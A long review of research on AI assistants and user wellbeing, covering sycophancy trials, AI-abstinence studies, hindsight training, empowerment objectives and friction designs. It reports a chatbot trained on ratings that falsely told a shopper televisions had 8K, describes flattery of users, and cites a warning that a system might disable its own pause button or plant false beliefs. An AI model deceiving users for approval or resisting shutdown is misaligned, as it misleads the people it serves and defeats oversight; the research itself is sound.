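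The trial shows that discussing a personal problem with AI brought no lasting benefit beyond that of a casual chat with the same AI. It doesn't show whether talking to AI has any effect, because the control group also talked to AI. Their chatbot gave advice too, and most people followed it. Suppose Nadia's wellbeing would be 50 points if she talked to nobody, and 53 after a conversation with GPT-4o about either her friend or her garden. Comparing the two conversations would show no difference, although each raised her wellbeing by 3 points. The comparison would also show no difference if both conversations lowered her wellbeing to 47.

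Luettgau and colleagues also didn't vary how agreeable their AI was, so the trial provides little evidence about sycophancy. Overall, their measure of sycophancy had no clear link to whether people followed the advice. But in a later, exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the AI had flattered them.

### When the AI knows its user

Assistants increasingly retain information about their users, which might make their agreement more persuasive. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the AI had no information about the user. For another, it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for a third, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

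Personalisation mattered less than repeated use. In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI each day and found it more competent and more useful. Neither kind of personalisation made them feel closer to it than the version with no information about them. Kirk and colleagues had also found that giving an AI access to past conversations had no effect on emotional or social health. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, slightly more people followed the AI's advice when it had personal information (77.7% against 73.6%), and those people reported slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up, though no higher than the hobby group's.

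Akbulut and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they felt seeking advice from others. After five days, people whose AI either knew nothing about them or remembered their conversations were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts than before. People whose AI had a profile of them from a questionnaire showed no such fall for friends and experts. The researchers suggest that an AI with a file on its user seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. This explanation is a guess. The study also had no group that used no AI, so some of the fall could have come from answering the same questions twice.

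If the fall is real, Nadia may lose something just by getting used to asking her assistant first, even if it never flatters her.

### Two weeks without AI

None of these trials compared AI use with ordinary life, the comparison that someone deciding whether to use an assistant would want. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. In mid-2026 they paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The table shows how the two-week group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations.

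| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | Not asked |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Not asked |
| Emotional state | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Sense of competence | No clear difference | +0.18 |
| Sense of autonomy | No clear difference | +0.18 |

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and few of their conversations were about relationships. Some of those who gave it up said they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. Asking a person takes more effort than asking an AI, and the person may be busy or unhelpful, but the request also starts a conversation. The two groups worked about the same number of hours, so the extra company doesn't seem to have taken time from work.

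Loneliness fell while emotional state hardly changed. A company that tracked only its users' moods would have missed the difference.

There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for a fortnight may expect to feel less lonely. The one-day group earned much less for taking part and dropped out more often, with 26% missing the final survey against 14% of the others, though correcting for this gap gave similar results. The effects are also small. In the two-week group, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, about as many as reported an improvement. And since the study removed AI altogether, it can't separate the effect of an assistant's agreeableness from that of its convenience.

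These findings also don't imply that people should give up AI. Zhao and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable because AI helps so much with work, and they suggest designing assistants that support contact between people. The gains in competence and autonomy appeared only after people were free to use AI again, and they then reported using it less than the one-day group did. Perhaps finding that they could manage without AI made using it feel more like a choice.

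The longer-term evidence is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily involved with chatbots tended to spend less time with others in person and to have lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original group were missing from the second survey. That survey also measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so people who had lost friends during the year may have turned to chatbots as a result.

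### People who say AI gave them more control

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from users' own accounts. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They collected video diaries and interviewed people for about two hours in their homes and offices. Participants most often mentioned a stronger sense of agency.

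Some of the gains were substantial. A father in Singapore whose son is autistic had not known what to ask the clinicians, and now felt able to judge whether they were any good. An American business owner credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A Singaporean woman believed that better-written emails had won her higher pay and more respect from male colleagues. Another said AI saved her enough time to take two-hour lunches with her coworkers, the opposite of the pattern Zhao and colleagues found.

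These accounts deserve weight because a loneliness score averaged over hundreds of people could easily fail to show that one woman left a cult. They also fit the view that most difficulty is worth removing. The father gained nothing from being confused by medical language, and once AI had explained it, he could take on the harder task of choosing care for his son.

But the study recorded perceived agency, which can differ from what people can actually do. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may last only briefly while skills decline. Several users shared this worry. One American caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and thought, "You're getting dumb." The researchers also recruited people who use AI every day, so they probably missed those who had found it useless or harmful and stopped. Google, which sells AI assistants, paid for the study.

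People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains. One of them, Angela, had lost a parent and grown apart from her friends and family. She credited AI with reversing her prediabetes and helping her leave her partner, and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". A chatbot may be far better for her than nobody. It may also make her less likely to look for another friend, and an interview at one point in her life can't show which effect matters more.

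These interviews don't necessarily conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that people felt more autonomous after a break from AI. An assistant can help someone do things she couldn't do before and also leave her feeling that she depends on it. A desire theorist would want to know whether Angela cares more about the new abilities or about the dependence.

### What is still missing

The average effects in the trials are small. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users, but the benefits add up in the same way. An average can also hide a few people who are badly affected. In the three-week study, the effects on the main outcomes were no stronger among people with weaker social ties. That is somewhat reassuring, but a general sample contains few people in a crisis.

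Four weeks is also too short to show whether a slight fall in satisfaction would fade as people get used to the AI or grow as they call their friends less often. In Zhao and colleagues' study, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely when they gave it up than newer users did, so the effects may build up over time. But the researchers couldn't assign how long people had been users, and early adopters may differ from others in many ways.

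The models have changed too. Luettgau and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Ibrahim and colleagues the November 2024 version. Newer assistants may be less sycophantic, but when Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the later ones tended to be more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model behaved like their own model at a dose of about 0.3. People became most attached at 0.5, but the friendliness started to put them off at the highest dose. Only Zhao and colleagues studied people using whatever assistants they normally used in 2026.

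The largest gap is that every result about friends and family comes from the person who used the AI. If an agreeable AI slowly made Nadia worse company, her friend would probably notice first, and Nadia might report only that her friend had become harder to talk to. These trials also didn't test whether people had become better or worse at handling a quarrel, or count how many friendships ended. A researcher could recruit pairs of friends, give one of each pair an agreeable assistant for a year, and ask the other how the friendship was going.

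## Would a better target or gentler optimisation solve the problem?

A year-long study of pairs of friends would measure an outcome that developers rarely use in training. If they could train on that outcome, Nadia's assistant might stop earning reward for messages that please her while her friendship weakens. Some researchers would drop satisfaction as the target and reward assistants for increasing people's control over their lives. Developers could also keep an imperfect measure and optimise for it less strongly.

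### Training on what happens later

Anderson and colleagues accept that immediate approval is a reasonable target for coding or summarising. They want companies to add at least one optional mode that trains on later outcomes, such as less regret, progress towards the user's goals and better relationships. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the truth, and ratings of single replies would not penalise the repetition.

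If Nadia reports after a month and 400 messages that she regrets how she handled a quarrel, her answer doesn't show which of the AI's replies to discourage. Across many users, the other influences on answers might average out, but people who answer a survey a month later may differ from people who ignore it. Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-ups can be biased and could tempt companies into surveillance. They counter that companies already optimise engagement, which also shapes people's lives, and nobody audits the effects.

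They suggest three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations and favours those that ended in less regret. The first two are still proxies. An assistant rewarded for inviting Nadia to see her friend's side could learn to add "How might she see this?" to a flattering reply.

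Users would also choose the assistant's role.

| Role | What the assistant does | In Nadia's quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Carries out the request | Writes the message |
| Collaborator | Thinks the problem through with her | Helps her work out what she is angry about |
| Coach | Challenges her when it matters | Asks whether she is avoiding a phone call |

Most assistants now act as concierges unless a safety rule stops them. An assistant acting as a coach would have to justify its challenges briefly, by citing Nadia's own goals or evidence, and she could overrule it. Some critics think companies could add such roles without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues answer that training on approval would keep undermining the role. That seems right, because the model would learn whichever style of coaching earned five stars.

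### Judging advice once the outcome is known

Developers can also simulate the delay. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. Another language model played the shopper, decided what to buy, and judged which of two conversations had served it better. In the usual version it judged straight after deciding, but in the hindsight version it first learned whether the product met its needs.

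Training chatbots on immediate judgments raised satisfaction while the purchases got worse. One chatbot told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the three options had 8K, when none did. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the two kinds of chatbot.

| Result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
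| Rating once the outcome was known (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by buyers' wish to return the item | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. A company that compared only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. But with the hindsight-trained chatbot, people's immediate ratings were correlated with actual benefit. An immediate rating may therefore be quite informative when the assistant hasn't learned to mislead the person giving it.

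A shopper's immediate rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, which the chatbot can influence. In the hindsight version, the outcome comes from a simulation that the chatbot's sales talk can't affect. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot still gains nothing by raising false hopes.

The method is harder to apply to a friendship. Someone can tell a buyer whether a television has 8K, but nobody can tell Nadia so easily whether she was right to send an ultimatum. If the assistant has convinced her that her friend was using her, she may look back on the break with relief. A model would also have to simulate the reaction of a friend described to it only in Nadia's complaints. The training also reduced flattery less than falsehood. On a standard benchmark, a score for avoiding invented claims rose from 0.44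 to 0.50, while a score for sycophancy fell from 0.685 to 0.667.

### Whether a richer measure only moves the problem

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to aim at human flourishing as well as at preventing harm. They compare this to psychology's shift from studying only mental illness to also studying what makes life go well. They want users and communities to define flourishing for themselves, and they warn that a system with hidden values could become paternalistic. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

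One of their suggested measures is whether an assistant helps someone finish a task while building the skills to do it, or at least supervise it, without help later. That would detect much of the skill loss that practice scores miss. Long studies are expensive, so they also want quick measures that predict later flourishing, such as changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection with others. But an assistant could raise Nadia's sense of competence just by praising her. The Turkish students who used the mathematics tutor wrongly felt that they had done better on the test.

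Adding measures can still reduce the harm, even though anything left out remains at risk, as in the earlier model of an incomplete proxy. Suppose Nadia has 9 units of time to divide between comfort, skill and friendship, and her wellbeing is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. An even split gives her about 5.2. An assistant that maximises only comfort spends all 9 units on it, which gives her 3. If the measure also includes skill, the assistant splits the time evenly between comfort and skill, which gives her about 4.2, although she still has no time for friendship.

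How easily the assistant can influence a measure probably matters more than how many items it contains. The same flattery could inflate Nadia's answers to twenty questions about how she feels. Asking her friend how things are going, or seeing how Nadia handles a difficult call without help, would be harder to distort. Similarly, the hindsight chatbot improved because its feedback no longer depended on the impression it had made.

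Someone must also decide how much each part of a richer measure counts. Laukkonen and colleagues note that when a language model is the judge and its principles conflict, it becomes a "black-box moral arbiter". They hope that an assistant with a long memory could put a user's lasting projects ahead of impulsive requests. But a request that looks impulsive may be the first sign that Nadia has changed her mind, and an assistant that holds her to her old goals would then overrule her. The Gradient recommends using imperfect measures of wellbeing while people continue to revise their idea of it, which at least leaves room to correct such mistakes.

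### Rewarding control instead of satisfaction

An assistant could instead earn reward for increasing a person's influence over what happens. Researchers call this influence empowerment. The standard formula for someone in situation s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is what the person does and S′ is the situation that results. The quantity I, called mutual information, measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the available actions.

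Suppose Nadia can phone her friend, write, visit or let the matter drop. If each reliably leads to a different result, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If her friend has blocked her number, phoning and writing have the same result as letting the matter drop, so only two results are possible and her empowerment falls to 1 bit. If nothing she does changes the result, it is zero. The assistant doesn't need to know which result she wants, and it gains nothing just by lowering her hopes, since the formula doesn't include them.

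*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person trying to walk down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could clear a path and let them walk. The paper's method, which maximises the person's empowerment, favours clearing the path. In one simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a person who was trying to reach a destination unknown to the assistant. One assistant had to choose between two possible destinations. The person always arrived, in about 2.6 steps, when one of the two was right, but only 55% of the time when neither was, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real destination. With an assistant that maximised empowerment, the person always arrived but took 4.8 steps.

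Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a difficult game of landing a spacecraft with help from an automatic copilot. Adding a small reward for empowerment raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering keeps the player's options open because the craft can still go in any direction, but the player wanted to land.

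Later methods measure how much influence a person has given how they actually behave, not how they would behave at best. Myers, Ellis and colleagues tested one in a cooking game with a simulated human player (*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, 2024). In one kitchen, the player and assistant together scored 91 points, against 69 when the assistant acted at random. The paper also proves that, over a long enough period, increasing this kind of influence helps people get what they want on average. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and that people could eventually reach any situation. Neither assumption fits Nadia, who wants one particular friend back and may not get another chance.

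Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained it to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To find that point, they used a language model to estimate the probability of each successive piece of text, and multiplied the probabilities together until the product fell below a threshold. If the pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running products are 0.90, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

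The 18 participants in a study preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted. So an assistant that does less can please its users more. But the study judged the assistant largely by approval and didn't test whether the programmers learned more or felt more in control.

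For Nadia, such an assistant might fill in the greeting and the date of the loan, then stop when she has to say what she is angry about. That would be close to ideal, but predictable words can still be important. If she has ended every quarrel for ten years by writing "don't worry about it", a good predictor would supply that phrase, and it may be what she needs to reconsider.

### Having options and using them

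Some of the best things people do leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and nobody wants an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. Promises and close friendships also reduce people's options. If Nadia promises to visit her friend every Sunday, an assistant that measures only her options will count the promise as a loss, although it may be what saves the friendship.

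People can also have too many options to use them well. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to allow for this by measuring power as

log₂ Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the chance that a person would achieve goal i if they pursued it. Squaring the chances favours reliable options. Two certain successes give 1 bit, while four goals with an even chance each give zero. In their model, people sometimes choose the wrong option by mistake, and more often when the menu is long. Someone who picks the option they want about 60% of the time from a menu of six might do so only 28% of the time from a menu of twenty. The longer menu then gives them less power, so an assistant using this measure would offer about six.

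This corrects for confusion but not for a failure to act. Nadia could be able to phone her friend, know that it would work, and still never do it. The measure would count that as power, because it is based on what she would achieve if she tried. Chan and colleagues' findings on retirement suggest that being able to choose matters a great deal, but people who retired by choice also did something with their freedom.

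The measure can also hide people's dependence on the system. Nadia might be able to bring about eight different results with her assistant's help (3 bits), but only two without it (1 bit). An assistant that assumes it will always be available has little reason to teach her anything. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will fail or start working against people, which would give it a reason to preserve their skills. They also warn that a system that considers itself very useful might disable its own pause button, and that a system might give people false beliefs about each other if that made its plans work better.

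Giving Nadia more power can leave her friend with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* showed that helping one user can reduce a bystander's control.

Earlier work on side effects mostly considered objects that a robot might break or put out of reach, whereas *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers bystanders who are also trying to act. An assistant that helped Nadia win every argument might leave her friend with no effective way to object. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) therefore give more weight to the people with the least power, so that some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to another who started with equal power. That would protect the friend only if the assistant included her in its calculations.

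### Choosing a good reply instead of the best one

Whatever the target, a system can search less hard for the highest score. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this, called quantilisation. The system draws options from a source of ordinary behaviour that people already trust, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction, q, instead of taking the best.

Suppose a trusted assistant could write Nadia any of 1,000 equally likely replies. Of these, 999 would help her by between 0 and 10 points, spread evenly, and each one's score equals its benefit. The remaining reply gets the highest score, but it would persuade her to drop her friend and leave her 200 points worse off.

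| How the system picks | Chance of the harmful reply | Average effect on Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| From all 1,000 | 0.1% | +4.8 |
| From the top 500 | 0.2% | +7.1 |
| From the top 100 | 1% | +7.4 |
| From the top 10 | 10% | −11.0 |
| The highest only | 100% | −200 |

Picking from the top tenth does best of these five. Picking from the top fraction q is also guaranteed to make any reply at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. With q at one tenth, no harm becomes more than ten times as likely, even if nobody foresaw it. But over 200 replies, a 1% risk each time gives an 87% chance of at least one harmful reply, compared with 18% for the trusted assistant.

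The guarantee is most useful against rare disasters, but most of the harms Nadia might face are common and mild. If a tenth of the ordinary replies flatter her and those replies score highest, an assistant that picks from the top tenth will flatter her every time. Assistants already often side with users, so developers would first need a less sycophantic source of ordinary behaviour.

Heitzig and Potham use a related method that makes better-scoring actions more likely but never certain. They hope this will limit the damage if their measure of power misses something important. In a small simulated world, a robot trained this way fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five training runs, so gentler optimisation didn't stop it from being useful there.

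A simpler approach is to set a threshold, such as an expected rating of four stars, and stop trying to improve a reply once it reaches that level. This removes the reward for turning a four-star reply into a five-star one. But the assistant can still reach four stars by any means, and flattery may be the easiest. A system that tries to make reaching the threshold almost certain could also go to extremes, such as lowering Nadia's hopes until nearly any reply satisfied her.

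Laukkonen and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. They think much current safety work leaves assistants in a wide middle zone, neither unsafe nor reliably good for people. Someone with a serious problem might lose a lot if an assistant settled for an adequate answer. How hard developers should optimise therefore depends on how good the measure is. They can optimise hard for whether a program runs correctly, but should optimise more gently for whether Nadia liked what the assistant told her about her friend.

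### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Laukkonen and colleagues also describe OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a written constitution.

Outsiders can hold the companies to these documents, but they can't tell from a written principle how much weight it gets in training. For example, a test published by Anthropic showed that its preference model neither favoured nor discouraged replies that took over people's decisions, although honesty was one of the model's aims.

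Anyone with access to an assistant can check some of its behaviour. A researcher could send each new version the same 100 accounts of a quarrel and count how often it sides with the user. Anderson and colleagues want companies to run such tests after every major update, and to state whether each mode optimises engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of what it rewarded in training.

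The claim that a mode improves people's lives is harder to check, because people who choose a coaching mode may already be more determined to change. A company could offer the mode to a random half of those who ask for it, make the others wait, and let independent researchers follow both groups. If the researchers also surveyed the users' friends, they would have some evidence that the assistant couldn't have produced just by pleasing its users.

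## Can useful difficulty be kept without forcing it on people?

A company that offered a coaching mode would have to hold back some help that its assistant could give at once. The assistant might ask for Nadia's own answer first, give a hint before a solution, or object to her plan. Researchers have tested several designs like these, and some help people learn or catch mistakes, though they usually take longer. But showing that a design works doesn't settle who should decide whether Nadia has to use it.

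### Asking for the person's own answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea by showing 199 people pictures of meals and asking them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

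When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who faced one of these obstacles followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the obstacles prevented less than half the harm done by the wrong advice. Across all the meals, the two groups with AI did about equally well (57% and 56%), which suggests that people with obstacles did slightly worse when the AI was right.

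People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it less. That is only a correlation, and the obstacles lowered average liking and trust only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Among people who enjoy thinking hard, the obstacles raised the share of fully correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier task of spotting the right ingredient.

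Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) built a version for chatbots in *Who Thinks First?*. People wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. The chatbot would discuss the subject from the start, but it offered to write text only once the person's draft stated a position and a reason. In Nadia's case, the assistant would ask what she wants to tell her friend and why, and only then offer a draft.

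Text copied from the AI made up 27% of these essays, compared with 47% of essays written with an ordinary chatbot. The writers reported more effort, but their satisfaction and frustration did not differ significantly. They spent about five minutes longer on the essay and about five minutes less on a later task, in which they checked passages for errors without AI. They were no better at telling sound passages from flawed ones. When the chatbot offered to write for them, fewer than half accepted.

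It isn't clear that stating a position was what helped. Su and colleagues gave another group the same chatbot but unlocked its writing on a timetable copied from someone else's session. In 16 cases the draft was still empty when the writing was unlocked. This group copied about as little AI text as the first group, so delay alone may be enough to reduce copying. They were slower at judging the passages, but the researchers recruited them later instead of assigning them at random, and a timer fault prevented 14 of the 94 from getting their scheduled unlock.

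The design may also have a drawback when someone wants help with a quarrel. People who had to state a position first included fewer counterarguments in their essays than people who used an ordinary chatbot. Perhaps committing to a view early makes people more eager to defend it. If so, an assistant that first asks Nadia what she is angry about should then ask what her friend would say.

### Hints, questions and when to stop

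An assistant can also ask questions instead of giving answers. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* tested six obstacles, one of which worked this way. People's recall of what they had written was 0.78, compared with 0.38 with an ordinary chatbot, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But one participant already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, so the questions only hindered them. Another obstacle required prompts of at least 20 words, and the chatbot replied in about half as many. One person got around the minimum by padding prompts with strings of repeated letters.

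With all six obstacles, people took longer on average than when they wrote without AI. Someone who wants that much effort could write without the chatbot. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people revising mathematics problems also took about twice as long when the AI asked questions instead of making suggestions, and they rated the suggestions as more practical.

The most encouraging result comes from a tutor that asked questions but eventually gave the answer. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for the sides of a fence. Everyone practised on three problems. After a mistake, some people saw the right answer, some saw the answer with an explanation, and some talked to an AI tutor that led them towards the answer with questions. The tutor told them the answer if they hadn't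 reached it after six replies.

People reached the right answer with the tutor's help after 64% of their mistakes. On harder versions of the practised problems, they scored 9 percentage points higher than people who had read explanations, although the difference was only just statistically significant. They did no better on other kinds of problem. The session took them nearly twice as long, yet they found it more interesting, less frustrating and less draining. Asher and colleagues had predicted that it would feel more burdensome. The reduction in burden was largest for people who knew least at the start.

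The test came right after the lesson, so it doesn't show lasting learning, and the extra practice time may account for some of the gain. People who solved more of their mistakes with the tutor also reported less frustration. This suggests that people tolerate questions that help them solve their mistakes, which is a reason to limit the number of questions. But the researchers didn't compare different limits, so six replies may be too many or too few. Wang (2026), in *Pingquanqi (平权器)*, proposes a more general limit on the burden each conversation may place on the user, but nobody has tested this design.

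People often don't use help they have to ask for. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in 18 American middle schools. Pupils used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and their test scores rose by less than a tenth of a standard deviation a year. A tutor that steps in after each mistake avoids this problem but gives pupils less say over when they get help.

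### When a plain answer works better

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared a chatbot that gives advice with one that asks questions. For the study, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of decisions designed to bring out common mistakes. One group had no AI, and another could click for advice. A third had to send at least one message to a chatbot that gave direct advice. The last had to use a "reflective" chatbot, which wouldn't give answers and asked questions to help them think.

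In one decision, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Those who had paid a large non-refundable fee were more likely to stick with the hotel, although the money was gone either way. The table shows how much each irrelevant detail swayed people's answers. It also includes a moral dilemma in which the detail may be relevant.

| What changed people's answers | No AI | AI gave advice | AI asked questions |
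|---|---|---|---|
| A large fee already paid for the worse room | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| One bad trip on the more reliable route | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| A random number shown before guessing daily births | 24,000 births | 2,000 births | No clear change |
| Whether saving five people meant switching a train or shoving a man | 71 points | 67 points | 56 points |

Direct advice greatly reduced three of these effects. The reflective chatbot clearly changed only the last one, by leading people to give more similar judgments of the two ways of killing one person to save five. Someone can have good reasons for thinking that shoving a man off a bridge is worse than diverting a train, so more consistent answers aren't necessarily better. Direct advice also made people easier to sway with a useless third option, which was there to make an expensive magazine subscription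 look attractive.

BIT then took the AI away and gave people two similar decisions. Neither chatbot had made a clear difference to their choices, so the questions hadn't taught people to avoid these mistakes, at least over a few minutes.

Only 65% of people assigned to the reflective chatbot finished the study, compared with 94% of those with no AI. Being asked to reflect probably wasn't the main reason people dropped out, because the chatbot that gave advice lost nearly as many and took just as long. BIT warns that with so many people missing, some results could shrink a lot or even reverse. Still, the trial gives no reason to make people reflect on a one-time decision that has a right answer, so Nadia's assistant should tell her which room to book if she wants to know.

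### The case against adding difficulty

Most difficulty in people's lives is more like the hotel booking than a quarrel with a friend. Nobody becomes wiser by waiting an hour on the phone to a tax office or having a migraine. Even when such difficulty teaches something, people may need the lesson only because of the difficulty. A woman who appeals against the refusal of a disability benefit may become an expert on the appeals process, but she would rather have received the benefit without having to appeal.

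Difficulty is also much harder on some people than others. If an assistant requires a first draft before it will help, writing one might take a confident writer two minutes and someone with dyslexia half an hour. It could leave a person with chronic fatigue without energy for the rest of the day. People who work long hours or care for relatives have less time for this. In BIT's trial, people who finished were more likely than those who dropped out to have above-median incomes. That is weak evidence, because BIT doesn't know why people left, and finishers were also less likely to have a job.

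An average can hide this inequality. Suppose that having to answer first gives every user 3 points of benefit, but the effort takes away 1 point from nine users in ten and 15 points from the tenth. The average user gains 0.6 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would keep the feature. But one user in ten is 12 points worse off, and the feature is probably worst for the people who most needed an assistant.

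Praise for struggle may come from people who can stop when they want, like a mountaineer, or who enjoy the effort, as a professor who recommends hard thinking usually does. If somebody told Jayamma, the brick carrier, that hard work gives life meaning, she might reasonably ask why the men at the kiln got lighter work and better pay.

This doesn't show that the people who praise struggle are wrong, because comfortable people can hold true views. Poorer people may also lose most when useful difficulty disappears. A rich family can hire a tutor who makes a child do the work, while a child whose only tutor is a free chatbot that gives answers may never have to do it. In Asher and colleagues' trial, the tutor's questions reduced the sense of burden most for the people who knew least. The unequal burden is therefore a strong argument against imposing the same difficulty on everyone, but it is also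 a reason to make good teaching available to people who can't pay for it.

The paternalism objection is different, because it would apply even if the difficulty did Nadia good. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own benefit. The assistant could write Nadia's message in seconds, so its only reason to refuse would be a judgment that she is better off without it. A defender could say that refusing isn't interfering, since a friend might decline too. But a friend has her own time to protect and may not want to take sides.

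In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky and there is time to speak, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. An assistant nearly always has time to speak. It can tell Nadia that she has asked for a draft after every quarrel this year and might want to write this one herself. If she still wants the draft, Mill's argument gives no reason to refuse it.

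His argument is about adults. Parents and teachers often make children do difficult things, and few people object to a school that sets its chatbot to give hints. Children can't yet judge how missing a skill will hurt them later, and the teacher answers to the parents for the decision. Neither reason applies to a company that sells an assistant to adults.

### Consent, reasons and a way out

If Nadia turns on a coaching mode, the assistant is doing what she asked when it holds back a draft. This is the simplest reply to the charge of paternalism, but agreement can be poor evidence of what someone really wants. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) points out that a person who has gradually handed over her judgment to a system may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing to an AI system can limit a person's later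 freedom in ways nobody could foresee when she agreed.

These warnings apply to easy assistants at least as much as to difficult ones. Nobody asks Nadia whether she consents to an assistant that finishes every message for her. If her satisfaction with it doesn't show that she chose it freely, it would be unfair to require perfect consent only for the coach. *Situating Vulnerability* suggests looking at how someone reached a decision, including whether she had real alternatives and could disagree. By that test, a company should describe both modes plainly when Nadia signs up and ask her again from time to time, instead of treating one click as permanent consent.

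Giving a reason also helps if Nadia can check it. If the AI says, "You told me in March that you wanted to handle quarrels yourself," she can confirm or correct this. She may have been talking about her sister, and not about a friend who owes her money. She can't do the same with "This will help you grow", which shows her only that the company thinks it knows best. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers what motivates its users, suggests guarding against paternalism in a similar way, by letting people edit what the system proposes.

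The most important protection is an override that lets users get help immediately without explaining why. In the example above, suppose the one user in ten who loses 12 points turns the feature off. The average gain across all users then rises from 0.6 to 1.8 points. Some users who would benefit from the feature will turn it off too, but the average stays above 0.6 as long as more than a third of those who would benefit leave it on. So even a developer who cared only about the average might want an override.

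Some people will skip useful difficulty if they can, but not everyone will. Pupils mostly ignored the Khanmigo tutor when they were free to, and many people who try an agreeable AI prefer it to a challenging one. But more than half of the writers who unlocked Su and colleagues' text generator never asked it for anything. In *Nonslop* (2026), a small study using a writing game that discouraged the use of AI, people were willing to do without readily available help. The default seems to matter a good deal, so a company might keep much of the benefit by having the assistant ask one easily skipped question before it drafts.

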